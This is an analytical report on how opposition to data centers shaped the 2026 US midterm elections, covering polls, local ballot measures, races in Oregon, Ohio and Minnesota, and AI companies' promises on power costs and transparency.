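Public opinion turned against data centers quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Heatmap poll from September 2025 in which 44% supported building them and 42% opposed it. In the exit poll a year later, three-quarters of voters opposed one in their community. Some of that change is real, since Politico asked the same question in January 2026 and found more support than opposition (37% to 28%). But the Heatmap and exit poll questions are too different to measure the change exactly.

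Opposition to data centers depends heavily on where they would be built. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centers in the nation as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. At least a quarter of these voters therefore opposed a data center in their own town without opposing data centers nationally. In the local ballot measures, voters were deciding about their own communities, so the results probably overstate opposition to the industry in general.

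The places that voted were also unusual because most already had a data center project to oppose. This was true of both Republican and Democratic places, so the results are good evidence that voters in both parties will oppose a nearby project, but poor evidence of what they think in places without one.

The content and wording of the ballot measures mattered too. Lundry averaged the restrictive side's share for each type:

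| Type of measure | Number | Average restrictive share |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory questions | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Process rules that do not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The forty-seventh measure, Perry's financial guarantee, got 87%. Across all types, measures that used the words "data center" averaged 76%, and the nine that did not averaged 64%. Even without Harwood's defeated measure, process rules averaged only 57%. Grove City's voter-approval rule passed with 55%.

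Lundry concludes that voters reject a data center they can picture but are less sure about a process rule. This is plausible, but the measures differed in more than wording, because process rules also cover other kinds of development, as opponents in Grove City pointed out.

The prospect of higher electricity bills had a similar effect in polls. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that support for a local data center halved when the question mentioned a $10 increase in monthly bills. Households in the PJM region could pay nearly that much, about $9 a month, because of data centers' effect on capacity prices. With a $25 increase, 48% of people who had been open to a project said they would oppose it.

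Opposing a data center is also different from opposing AI. Lundry describes an October 29 TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters in which higher electricity bills were the leading concern about data centers, at 23%. Harm from AI and strain on the grid tied for second at 15%, followed by water use at 13%. OpenAI paid for the survey and might prefer voters to worry about bills rather than AI, but other polls also found that bills were a major concern. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Brookings, 77% worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates.

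Some people connected the two subjects. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at the Newsweek event that people in his focus groups called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would increase surveillance. Some of them were not persuaded by hearing that data centers support GPS and Netflix, because those services already worked. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, said the voters he met were less angry about any particular use of AI than about feeling that the world was moving out of their control.

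### Where the parties' leaders disagreed

Members of Congress were much more divided than their voters. Newsweek used voting records and public statements to rate every sitting member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The party averages were close on the other four subjects: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security.

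This put Republican lawmakers at odds with many of their own voters, although the exit polls asked about a data center in the voter's community and the ratings covered national policy. A Republican might want the United States to build more data centers than China does and still not want one near their home.

President Trump was the industry's most prominent supporter. In August he wrote that communities had no reason to refuse data centers unless they wanted to be "backwards and poor." He also said that if he were a mayor or governor he would want one for the jobs and taxes, but admitted that data centers needed "a little public relations help," according to Levy. In September he called the opposition a "SICK conspiracy" that only China was happy about, as quoted in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

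Not all Republicans shared Trump's support for data centers. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had raised concerns about rising electricity rates and the unchecked spread of data centers by November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aimed to keep households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers needed, but the bill failed. Many Republicans moved away from Trump's position during the year, though Governor Kemp of Georgia defended data centers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) therefore exaggerated in calling Trump perhaps the only national politician who had anything good to say about them.

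Democrats were also divided. Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed pausing construction nationwide. Mamo opposed a nationwide pause because parts of the country want the economic development. Building trades unions, many of which usually support Democrats, have lobbied for data centers in Congress and sent members to town meetings to answer complaints. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicted that the party would split over AI policy because many different types of Democrats had won.

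Party was a weaker guide to the positions of state politicians. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on large data centers, but Maine's Democratic governor vetoed a moratorium. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promoted data centers before telling the state's environmental regulator to halt their permits on September 21, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate for governor criticized the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, for being too friendly to technology companies. Shapiro then signed an order with new rules for data centers.

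Candidates also sounded different from the sitting lawmakers whom Newsweek rated. According to Brookings, a Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026 found that both parties' comments about data centers went from mostly positive to significantly negative. Republicans were the more negative party. Candidates risk little by posting, whereas Newsweek's ratings also include votes that lawmakers may have cast before public opinion changed. Many of the candidates were also challengers with no record to defend.

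### Did data centers decide votes for Congress?

Stanciuc reported that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers had played a major or crucial part in how they voted for Congress. But the day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Much of this disagreement comes from the questions pollsters asked.

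| Survey | What people chose or named | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers as "crucial" | About 25% |
| NBC poll, October | AI data centers as the country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot.ai | Data centers as the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI as what drove their vote | 1% |
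| New York Times/Siena, October | AI or data centers as their most important issue, in a free-choice question | Under 0.5% |

The last figure comes from Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, and the October NBC result from Reason.

These results are more consistent than they look. NBC's 56% combines 23% who said "crucial" with 33% who said "major," and the 23% is close to the AP's figure. Voters in the NBC poll could call many issues important, and data centers' 56% was well below the figures for government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). When people had to choose a single issue, almost nobody chose data centers.

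An experiment in the TrueDot survey suggests that the wording also raised the NBC figure. TrueDot randomly divided its respondents into two groups. It asked the first group how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some." It asked the second group whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, with a follow-up question only for people who said yes. In that group, 33% said that data centers had influenced them.

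The wording of the first question implies that data centers may have had some influence, and many people are willing to agree, while the second makes it easy to answer that data centers had none. OpenAI's funding is a reason to be cautious about how TrueDot chose its questions, but the 24-point difference itself is hard to dismiss because respondents were split at random.

Reason made the best case that data centers did matter. Almost nobody would have named them as a top issue in 2024, so even 3% doing so was a large change. Their effect on electricity prices also connected them to the cost of living, many voters' main concern. Some Democrats whose ads emphasized data centers did worse than Democrats whose ads did not, but Reason argued this could be because Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, so voters saw less difference between the two parties' candidates.

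That argument is somewhat plausible, since a voter who named the cost of living may have been thinking partly of an electric bill. But accepting it makes the claim hard to test, because almost any vote about prices could then count as a vote about data centers.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that the issue helped Democrats, because most voters who opposed local data centers backed Democratic candidates. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, so most opponents would have backed Democratic candidates even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center but still voted mainly for Republicans. If Republicans were about a third of all voters, one voter in five was a Republican who opposed a local data center.

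Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters in a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But a party can lead on an issue without gaining many votes from it if voters care more about other things or would have supported that party anyway. Hashim's judgment therefore fits the evidence on the congressional elections better than the 56% does.

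Some voters were angrier about how officials had behaved than about the data centers. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, while 23% said the data centers themselves had.

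## How did the issue affect races between candidates, as in Washington County, Oregon?

Critics of data centers won several closely watched local races in November 2026, but most of those wins had more than one plausible cause. The best evidence that the issue changed a result comes from two small Minnesota towns, where the candidates took opposite sides on a single project. In Washington County, Oregon, data centers were a leading issue and their critics won nearly everywhere, but the race for the county's top job was so close that many factors could have decided it. The national swing toward Democrats is enough to explain Sherrod Brown's win in Ohio's US Senate race.

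### Why Hillsboro has so many data centers

Washington County, just west of Portland, has more data centers than any other part of Oregon, according to Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Nafisa Fai elected as Washington County chair following razor-thin race* (2026). The data centers cluster around Hillsboro, the county's largest city, where Intel and other technology companies were already established.

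Willamette Week's *Data Center Backlash Decided an Oregon Senate Race in the Silicon Forest* (2026) lists the city's other attractions as cheap power, generous tax incentives and easy access to fiber-optic cables across the Pacific. A short route to those cables reduces delays for customers in Asia. Oregon also has no sales tax, so companies pay none on their servers.

The city set aside industrial land on its northern side, and data centers there do not need much of it. Dias (2026), in a presentation for the city, counted 18 sites that were built, under construction or seeking permits. They covered 430 acres, or 8% of the North Hillsboro Industrial Area, which is less than the 607 acres of Meta's planned site in Piqua. (Willamette Week counted 21 active sites, perhaps because it defined a site differently.)

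Hillsboro city staff approve data centers through an administrative review, without a council vote on each one. Oregonians can petition for local referendums only on legislative decisions, so opponents in Hillsboro usually had no rezoning to overturn. This may be one reason the dispute became an issue in candidate races there.

### The dispute over tax breaks and farmland

Under Oregon's enterprise zone program, a company that invests in a designated area can avoid property tax on its new buildings and equipment for three to five years. Willamette Week put the value of Hillsboro's tax breaks for data centers at about $85 million a year, or roughly $4 million per site. The city would have received only part of that money, because it shares property tax with schools, the county and other local bodies. Some of the companies might also have built elsewhere without the exemption.

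Hillsboro officials said they had little choice about individual applications because state law requires staff to approve any that meet the standards. This is a fair defense of the staff but a weaker one of the council, which renewed the zone in 2017. The zone's boundary also expanded in 2024.

State lawmakers passed a pause on new enterprise zone applications from data centers in March 2026, but it did not begin until June 6. Tualatin Riverkeepers, a local environmental group, complained in *Data Centers* (2026) that companies were hurrying to apply before the deadline and that the pause covered only urban areas, while most of the proposed expansion was on rural land.

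Farmland had been a source of conflict in the area for decades. Oregon draws urban growth boundaries around its cities to keep development off the farms and forests outside. State Senator Janeen Sollman, a Hillsboro Democrat, sponsored a bill in 2026 that would have moved Portland's boundary to take in 1,700 more acres near Hillsboro. An amendment reduced this to 373 acres of industrial land. The bill would also have allowed some new data centers, though not standalone ones. Sollman withdrew the bill.

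By June, dozens of angry residents were crowding into City Hall. On July 27, the Hillsboro council unanimously adopted Oregon's first moratorium on land use applications for data centers, to last 120 days, according to *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (Bartholomew, 2026). It also covered expansions and battery storage sites, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026). In October the council approved zoning rules on where data centers could go. The incumbents had therefore moved somewhat closer to their critics' position before anyone voted.

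### What Oregon's 2025 law did

Oregon had already addressed electricity costs in 2025 with House Bill 3546, known as the POWER Act. The law required the state's utility regulator to put data centers and cryptocurrency mines that use more than 20 MW in their own class of customers, with rates that reflect what it costs to serve them. New customers of this size must sign contracts of at least ten years, with minimum payments.

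The law takes the same approach as the large-load tariffs in other states and has similar limits. It applies to the investor-owned utilities that the state regulates, including the one that serves Hillsboro, but not to the publicly owned utilities and cooperatives that supply some of Oregon's other data centers. It also does not address property tax or farmland, the main disputes in Hillsboro.

Although Sollman cosponsored the law, she lost the May 2026 Democratic primary to Myrna Muñoz, an educator who attacked her over the bill to expand the growth boundary. Sollman told Willamette Week that she had knocked on 2,700 doors and that some longtime supporters asked, "Why do you love data centers?"

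In its headline, Willamette Week credited the data center backlash with deciding the primary. Sollman's account supports that, and a defeated candidate has little reason to exaggerate how unpopular her position was. But the groups that paid for ads against her had other grievances. She had opposed unemployment pay for striking workers, which angered powerful unions, and had backed a school funding plan that the teachers' union considered a betrayal. Those groups evidently thought data centers would persuade more voters than their own complaints. The ads may also explain why so many people raised the subject during door-to-door canvassing.

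### The November races

Many candidates in Washington County ran as a progressive bloc, including three who sought seats on Hillsboro's council as the "seeds of change." OPB's *Data centers, ICE and the DSA* (2026) called data centers with generous tax breaks a defining issue of the election.

| Race | Critic of data centers | Main opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| County chair | Nafisa Fai | Pam Treece | Fai won by 745 votes |
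| County commission, District 4 | Kipperlyn Sinclair | Steve Callaway | Sinclair led 50.7% to 48.5% when Callaway conceded |
| Hillsboro council, Ward 1 | Diana Jackson | Luis Garcia | Jackson led 44.8% to 24.7% in a field of four |
| Hillsboro council, other two seats | Karim Delgado and Dorian Russell | Several | Both won |

Fai and Treece were both already county commissioners. During the campaign, Fai proposed a countywide moratorium on data centers, but no other commissioner supported it. Treece, a former executive at the utility Pacific Power, ran as the more moderate and experienced candidate.

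OPB's *Commission races test progressive strength in Washington County* (2026) reports that Treece also raised more money, with over $275,000 in donations between the May primary and October 27, compared with just over $182,000 for Fai. Treece's largest donor was the chief executive of Columbia Sportswear, who gave $40,000, and the county's Chamber of Commerce gave her $25,000. Fai's largest contribution, also $25,000, came from AFSCME, a public employees' union. None of the big donors OPB named was a data center company.

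The District 4 candidates differed more clearly on tax breaks. Callaway, a former mayor of Hillsboro, had been on the council when it renewed the enterprise zone. Sinclair, a current councilor, promised to "end data center sprawl on our prime farmland" and lower utility rates, according to the Sinclair campaign. The vote shares come from The Portland Focal's *Kipperlyn Sinclair Wins Washington County District 4 Commissioner Race* (2026) and were not final.

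In Ward 1, Jackson beat an incumbent, Cristian Salgado, who finished third with 16%, according to The Portland Focal's *Progressive Slate Wins All Three Hillsboro City Council Races* (2026). Salgado had joined the council in 2025 by appointment rather than election. The council adopted its moratorium three months before the vote, but this evidently did little to help his campaign.

### Did data centers decide the Oregon races?

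Local reporting gives good evidence that data centers helped unite the progressive candidates and gave them something to campaign on. OPB also reported that the industry's wealth had provoked a backlash against politicians who granted it tax breaks. But its coverage of the results also credited opposition to the Trump administration and cited no poll of why people in the county voted as they did.

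The wider results look like a victory for the county's Democratic Party, which endorsed 17 candidates. Fifteen of them had won by mid-November, according to OPB's *Progressives dominate in Washington County elections* (2026), and Fai's win made it 16. Republicans held a majority on the officially nonpartisan county commission six years earlier and will now have no seats there.

Many other things influenced the race for chair. In September the sitting chair, Kathryn Harrington, made an obscene gesture at Fai during a public meeting and then resigned. Harrington had endorsed Treece and given her $10,000, which Treece returned. In October Fai's campaign had a scandal over an upside-down American flag.

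If 373 people had switched from Fai to Treece, Treece would have won. Data centers could easily have changed that many votes in a county of about 600,000 people, but so could the gesture, the flag or either candidate's record. Even if data centers did decide the race, that would reveal very little about how many people cared about them.

The May primary also suggests that voters divided along ordinary political lines. Fai got 39%, Treece 33% and a Republican, Jenny Kamprath, 27%. In November, Fai and Treece each got about half. If their own supporters stayed with them, about three-fifths of Kamprath's voters went to Treece, the candidate who did not back the moratorium. This estimate is rough because many more people vote in November. In other states, most Republicans took the restrictive side on ballot measures that were only about data centers.

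The winners had priorities beyond data centers. On its home page, Diana Jackson's campaign put affordable housing first and promised to protect farmland, but did not mention data centers. After her win, Fai told OPB she wanted to expand housing, lower utility costs and resist federal immigration enforcement.

### Sherrod Brown and Jon Husted in Ohio

In Ohio, Brown made data centers a central theme of his campaign to return to the US Senate and called his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers." Husted had been lieutenant governor while the state was attracting the industry. The label was not entirely fair, since Husted also sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to protect household bills.

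Zuckerman and Tobias (2026) wrote in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election* that affordability and the expansion of data centers both "played heavily" in the campaign. They reported that Brown led by 48.6% to 46.5% with 87% of the vote counted.

Brown needed a much smaller swing than Trump's 11.2-point margin in Ohio in 2024 suggests. He had lost his own Senate race that year by less than 4 points, before data centers were a major issue. Democrats also took Republican seats in Texas, North Carolina and South Carolina on the same night.

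Before the vote, David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, gave a simpler explanation: "The biggest factor right now is that Trump's popularity has plummeted" (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). He also thought economic worries had made Ohio competitive. Higher electricity bills may have been one of those worries.

Many Ohioans who wanted to stop data centers must have voted for Husted. If voters had the same views as respondents to the Bowling Green poll, where 71% favored a temporary ban, at least 17% of voters favored the ban and chose Husted. They would make up more than a third of his supporters. Brown got less than half the vote, although the side favoring restrictions won every local measure in the state. His attacks may still have won him some votes, which may have mattered in a race this close.

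### Two Minnesota towns

The local races in Minnesota are better evidence. Google planned a data center in Pine Island, a town of 4,000 people near Rochester. Mark Lang, who opposed it and had never run for office, won two-thirds of the vote for mayor against the interim mayor, who supported it, according to MPR News' *Data center backlash ousts incumbents in some Minnesota towns* (2026).

In Hermantown, near Duluth, Google planned a data center of 1.7 million square feet. Two newcomers who opposed it, Emma Richtman and Candi Mock, won the two council seats with 36% and 28% of the vote. They beat an incumbent who had voted a week earlier to approve the project. If each voter could choose two candidates, as is usual when two seats are open, Richtman's 36% of the votes could have come from as many as 72% of voters.

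Richtman and Lang had no political record and entered politics because of the data center, so their wins are harder to explain by party or long service. Jack Liabraaten, a Republican in Hermantown, told MPR News that he had voted for both Richtman and Mock and that the project was being "shoved down our throats."

Even there, a vote for an opponent was not always a vote against data centers. Two Hermantown officials had signed nondisclosure agreements that kept them from discussing the project for more than a year. Leann Fahlsing, a lifelong resident, said she did not know whether she was for or against it but objected to the lack of transparency. Lang said of Pine Island, "What we were really against is how we were left out of the loop."

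Reporters are also more likely to write about a data center dispute when an incumbent loses. Laissle (2026) reported in *Rural Hall voters unseat mayor, council member after data center dispute* that the mayor and a council member in Rural Hall, North Carolina, lost after a year of controversy over a proposed data center. But Republicans kept all three county commission seats in Effingham County, Georgia, despite a local debate over data centers, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Democrats See Signs of Political Change After Election* (2026).

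### What an elected opponent can do

A ballot measure is better evidence of what people think about data centers than a candidate race, because voters can decide on it without also choosing a party or a housing policy. In Piqua, the restriction and the recalls were separate questions, so voters could oppose Meta's project and still keep their mayor, or do the reverse. A Hillsboro resident who disliked the tax breaks but distrusted the progressive candidates could not vote on the tax breaks separately.

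Electing an opponent of data centers can achieve more than passing a ballot measure. Unlike voters deciding on a ban or a referendum, officials can negotiate with a developer, ask for quieter equipment, refuse to sign nondisclosure agreements and change the rules when a new kind of project appears.

Fai found with the moratorium that a single official cannot do much without allies. The county commission has five members, so she and Sinclair will need a third vote. A county's zoning power normally stops at city limits, so even if the county passed a moratorium, the city would still make most decisions in Hillsboro.

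The three new members of Hillsboro's council will also need support from colleagues. They can try to change the enterprise zone, but the state controls much of the program. The previous council had already planned to lobby for higher wage requirements and limits on companies that apply for tax breaks in phases, according to the City of Hillsboro.

The new council members' first real opportunity to influence data center development may be the next set of land use rules. City staff are drafting building standards and environmental requirements for data centers, and studies of the centers' economic and environmental effects are under way. The council scheduled a November 17 vote on extending the moratorium, which would give staff until late May 2027 to finish, according to The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026). On that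 schedule, the new members would help decide how strict the rules are.

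## How did AI companies and data center developers respond?

Long before the election, the largest AI companies promised to pay for their own electricity. Two days after the election, OpenAI published a longer list of commitments to the towns where it builds, and its chief financial officer then said that the company would keep expanding. Regulators can enforce some of these promises, but others depend on the company choosing to keep them. None of them would exempt a large data center from a 25 MW limit.

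### Promises to pay for power

AI companies began promising to cover their electricity costs in January 2026, when President Trump was warning that Americans should not "pick up the tab" for data centers' power, according to *OpenAI pledges to cover energy costs as Stargate project expands*. Microsoft said it would pay utility rates high enough to cover the cost of its power and would invest in replenishing water, Ramesh reported in the American Bazaar. OpenAI made a similar promise about power roughly a week later. Anthropic followed in February, as Deutscher (2026) noted in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. In March, large technology companies also promised to protect other customers from higher capacity prices, but PJM's market monitor said they could not do so under the current rules.

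OpenAI's Stargate program aims to build 10,000 MW of US data centers by 2029, and by January the company had plans for more than half of that, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). Its power arrangements varied by site. In Milam County, Texas, the developer SB Energy planned to build and pay for new generation and storage that would supply most of one campus's power. In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy would use its existing resources, and the project would pay for new batteries, according to OpenAI's *Stargate Community*.

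The Michigan arrangement could lower other customers' bills if DTE does have spare capacity. But it appears to be for the data center in Saline Township, where residents had wanted a referendum and lost their chance to hold one. A photograph in Sataua (2026), *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*, shows them still protesting in July.

That same month, OpenAI made its plainest promise about electricity bills in Effingham County, Georgia, outside Savannah, where it plans a 3,200 MW data center that Georgia Power has agreed to supply. "Electricity rates will not go up for residents because of this project," the company wrote in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*. It added that state rules forbid passing the project's costs to existing customers. News reports describe the 2025 rule change as letting Georgia Power charge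 its largest customers the full cost of serving them. This is a weaker protection, because the utility could also agree to charge less. The elected commissioners can examine the deal, but residents cannot see its prices.

### What OpenAI offered after the vote

On November 5, OpenAI published a "National Community Compact" and proposals for new laws in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. The company repeated the January promise to pay for electricity and grid upgrades. It also said it would post financial guarantees before major spending begins, so that other customers do not pay if it delays or cancels a project.

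OpenAI also committed to sharing information about its projects. Before construction, it will publish its building plans, noise projections and the number of jobs it expects to create. It will commission independent noise studies and report how much water and electricity its data centers use. Each project will also have a "local compact" with its own terms, annual updates and a contact person for residents' questions, according to Deutscher.

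Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, presented all this as a response to the election, writing that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action." But OpenAI told Fortune that it had worked on the compact for months and that the document mostly put its existing practices in writing (Gioino, 2026, *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*). Before the vote, Axios reported that OpenAI was preparing a publicity campaign for the days after it, according to the Ukrainian article *OpenAI may rename its data centers "AI compute campuses"* (Syzov, 2026). The election probably affected the timing and tone of the announcement more than its contents.

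The compact covers only data centers that OpenAI owns and operates, but OpenAI often uses buildings that belong to others. Vantage is the developer in Port Washington, and Related Digital is building the Saline Township data center for Oracle and OpenAI. Residents of those places would need similar promises from the developer, though they might reasonably assume that OpenAI's promises apply to them.

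The financial guarantees could be valuable, depending on their size. In the earlier example, where a utility builds for a data center that never opens, the other customers owe $150 million a year. A $300 million guarantee would cover that for two years. After that, they would pay for the unused equipment unless the utility found another large customer.

OpenAI's guarantee covers the cost of power plants and lines, while the bond that voters in Perry, Ohio, had just required backs a promise of local tax revenue. Gioino describes them as the same safeguard, but a town could lose the tax revenue it had expected even if electricity customers paid nothing extra.

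### Who could enforce the promises

A company can change its own policy, so a promise is more reliable once it is part of a contract, a utility tariff or a law. The table shows how a town or state could make each kind of promise binding.

| Promise | What could make it binding | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the full cost of power and grid upgrades | A large-load tariff or a contract with the utility | State utility regulators |
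| Cover the costs of a canceled project | A bond or deposit | The utility and its regulators |
| Use less power when the grid is strained | A contract with the utility or grid operator | The utility, from its meter |
| Report water and electricity use | A development agreement | The water and electric utilities |
| Study noise before building | A development agreement or noise ordinance | The town, with its own measurements |
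| Stop requiring nondisclosure agreements | A state law | Officials whom a developer asks to sign |
| Pay for local services | A signed grant agreement | The school or agency that gets the money |

The promise to pay for power is the easiest to enforce, because regulators already review utility contracts and rates. The local compacts are harder to judge. A town that signs one as part of a development agreement may be able to sue if the company breaks it, but residents may have little recourse beyond complaining if OpenAI only publishes the terms.

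### Changes to power and water use

The day before the election, OpenAI promised to reduce electricity use at campuses it directly develops when extreme weather or another emergency strains the grid, according to *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026). Google and the chipmaker Nvidia are also interested in data centers that can reduce their electricity use in this way.

The idea makes sense because utilities have to build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest. If the planned Effingham County campus could cut its use by a quarter during those hours, Georgia Power would need 800 MW less capacity to serve it. But the utility can count on that reduction only if the contract requires it. Otherwise it has to build enough to run the campus at full power during those hours.

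A data center can cut its use of grid power by postponing some of its computing, which doesn't disturb its neighbors, or it can keep computing and run its backup generators. Diesel generators would relieve the grid but expose neighbors to exhaust and noise.

Microsoft promised to replenish water, which companies usually do by paying for projects such as wetland restoration or leak repairs and counting the gallons over a whole year. These projects can help a river or an aquifer, but unlike a limit on daily use, they do not reduce peak demand on a town's water system.

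### Money for towns

OpenAI says it has committed $80 million to Effingham County on top of its taxes. Sataua reported that this includes $4.8 million for free school meals for all 14,000 students in the county. *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* (Lannigan, 2026) puts the cost of the 1,400-acre campus at $20 billion, so the $80 million is 0.4% of the total. The meals grant comes to about $340 per student, or just under $2 a day over a 180-day school year. It would last about a year unless other programs pay much of the cost.

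County leaders said the project could eliminate the county's property tax on owner-occupied homes and create up to 1,000 permanent jobs. That tax cut would be worth more to most homeowners than the grants because it would continue every year. The jobs figure is at least five times what Bahar and Wright found for a typical county after its first large data center, though this campus would be far larger than most.

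OpenAI announced its proposed data center on July 22 and held an open house the next day. Residents packed the hall to denounce the plan, which had taken them by surprise, according to Van Brimmer (2026), in *Hot topic, cool reception. Residents denounce proposed OpenAI data center*.

Meta's $8 million pledge to Piqua, Ohio, was 0.8% of that project's stated cost of $1 billion, twice OpenAI's share in Georgia. The comparison looks different per megawatt. Stanciuc puts the Piqua data center at up to 1,400 MW, almost nine times the estimate from its floor area. At that size, Meta offered about $5,700 per megawatt and OpenAI $25,000. (One of the Piqua figures is probably misleading. At the $10 million per megawatt estimated for Janesville, $1 billion would pay for only 100 MW, so the 1,400 MW may include later expansion.)

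OpenAI tried a more gradual approach in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy is developing a data center on private land and on cleaned-up federal land at a former uranium enrichment plant. Two townships in neighboring Adams County adopted zoning in November. In August, OpenAI said it would keep meeting residents, unions and local officials to write an "Ohio Community Compact," and report every year on local hiring, community spending, water and energy. Local families told the company that childcare was a priority, according to Sataua.

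OpenAI asked people about the terms of the project, which is better than guessing what they need, but it didn't ask whether to build it. Many people who signed petitions elsewhere in Ohio wanted a say in that decision too.

### Nondisclosure agreements and a new name

Amazon and Microsoft said before the election that they no longer used nondisclosure agreements in talks with local governments, according to Syzov. OpenAI's compact includes a similar promise. Ending these agreements addresses one of the opponents' best-supported complaints and is a relatively small concession for the companies.

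The wording of OpenAI's promise still leaves some room for secrecy. Deutscher describes it as a pledge not to use nondisclosure agreements, but Sataua describes it more narrowly, as a pledge not to require officials to sign one as a condition of talks. OpenAI can still ask officials to protect security details, trade secrets and "competitively sensitive information." A developer could argue that a project's size or the price of its power is competitively sensitive. The pledge also does not cover other developers, who may keep a customer's name secret, as J5 did for Meta in Piqua.

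OpenAI also began calling its data centers "compute campuses." A spokesperson said the name better described "the scale and role of the infrastructure," according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's plan to make data centers less hated* (2026). OpenAI argues in a policy paper that the sites do more for the local economy than the term "data center" suggests, because frequent hardware upgrades create steady work for technicians and suppliers. Some suppliers may get steady work, but most studies of earlier data centers found few permanent jobs.

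Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, told Sataua that a new name works best after a company has improved the product. "A campus implies a university, not a warehouse," he said. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought the name might confuse people at first but would not change their minds once they saw the building.

Lehane explained the opposition by saying that data centers had become a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control. There is some evidence for this, since voters in Pine Island and Hermantown, Minnesota, complained more about secrecy than about the buildings. But the view is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building, because it lets the company respond with grants and meetings instead of choosing another site. People who object to a constant hum or the loss of a particular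 field are objecting to the data center itself.

### Campaign money and lobbying

The industry's supporters spent at least $3 million on Josh Tolbert's losing campaign for Georgia's Public Service Commission, the largest documented sum from the industry's side. Climate groups spent less on the Democratic candidates, who probably gained more from the national swing and anger over electric bills than from advertising.

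Advertising helps most when voters know little about a question, but small-town residents have often spent months arguing with their neighbors about a data center before it is on the ballot. Offers of money can also come too late, as Meta's did in Piqua. Business groups do sometimes win, as they did in Harwood.

Companies also lobbied state officials directly. In August, Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's chief technology officer for computing, wrote to Governor Greg Abbott of Texas that AI infrastructure should "pay its own way," use water responsibly and operate openly (Ruddarraju, 2026). Abbott paused new grid connections for data centers that month and ordered a halt to their permits in September. In November he lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned for a moratorium.

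After the election, OpenAI asked lawmakers to write some of its promises into law. Its policy paper proposes limits on nondisclosure agreements and a requirement that data center developers cover their electricity costs, according to Deutscher. Critics should welcome this because it would make the promises enforceable. It would also help OpenAI by removing the advantage that more secretive competitors have when they buy land.

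The paper also calls for incentives for AI companies that use less power when the grid is strained. OpenAI had already promised to do this at its own campuses. The incentives could still be worthwhile if they persuade other companies to do the same, but customers might pay OpenAI for something it had offered to do anyway.

None of the proposals that Deutscher lists would override local bans. In its *Public policy agenda*, OpenAI supports a federal framework that would replace state laws on the safety risks of the most advanced AI models. But those laws regulate the models, so replacing them would not by itself permit anyone to build a data center in Trenton or Piqua.

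The building trades unions that lobbied for data centers have a greater interest than the AI companies in building locally, because a company can build in another state if a town turns it down, while a local electrician may have to leave home to follow the work.

### Projects after the election

At least one developer seems to have lost its project. Hubbard, Ohio, passed its ban by 76% to 24%, and the mayor has since said that a proposed 300 MW data center there is dead, according to Gioino. Amazon had plans in two other Ohio towns that voted for limits. It had proposed a $2 billion campus in Sunbury, where the ban passed by 79% to 21%, and Gioino reports that it was already building a 250 MW data center in Trenton. (Local reports name Prologis as the builder of a data center there, so Amazon may be its customer.)

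Companies also kept announcing new projects. On the same day as OpenAI's compact, Google said it would build a $17 billion data center in Wyoming, pay the full cost of its electricity and finance the grid upgrades it needs. A company does not choose a site of that size in two days, so Google must have been planning the project well before the election. The announcement therefore does not show that Google was retreating from Ohio.

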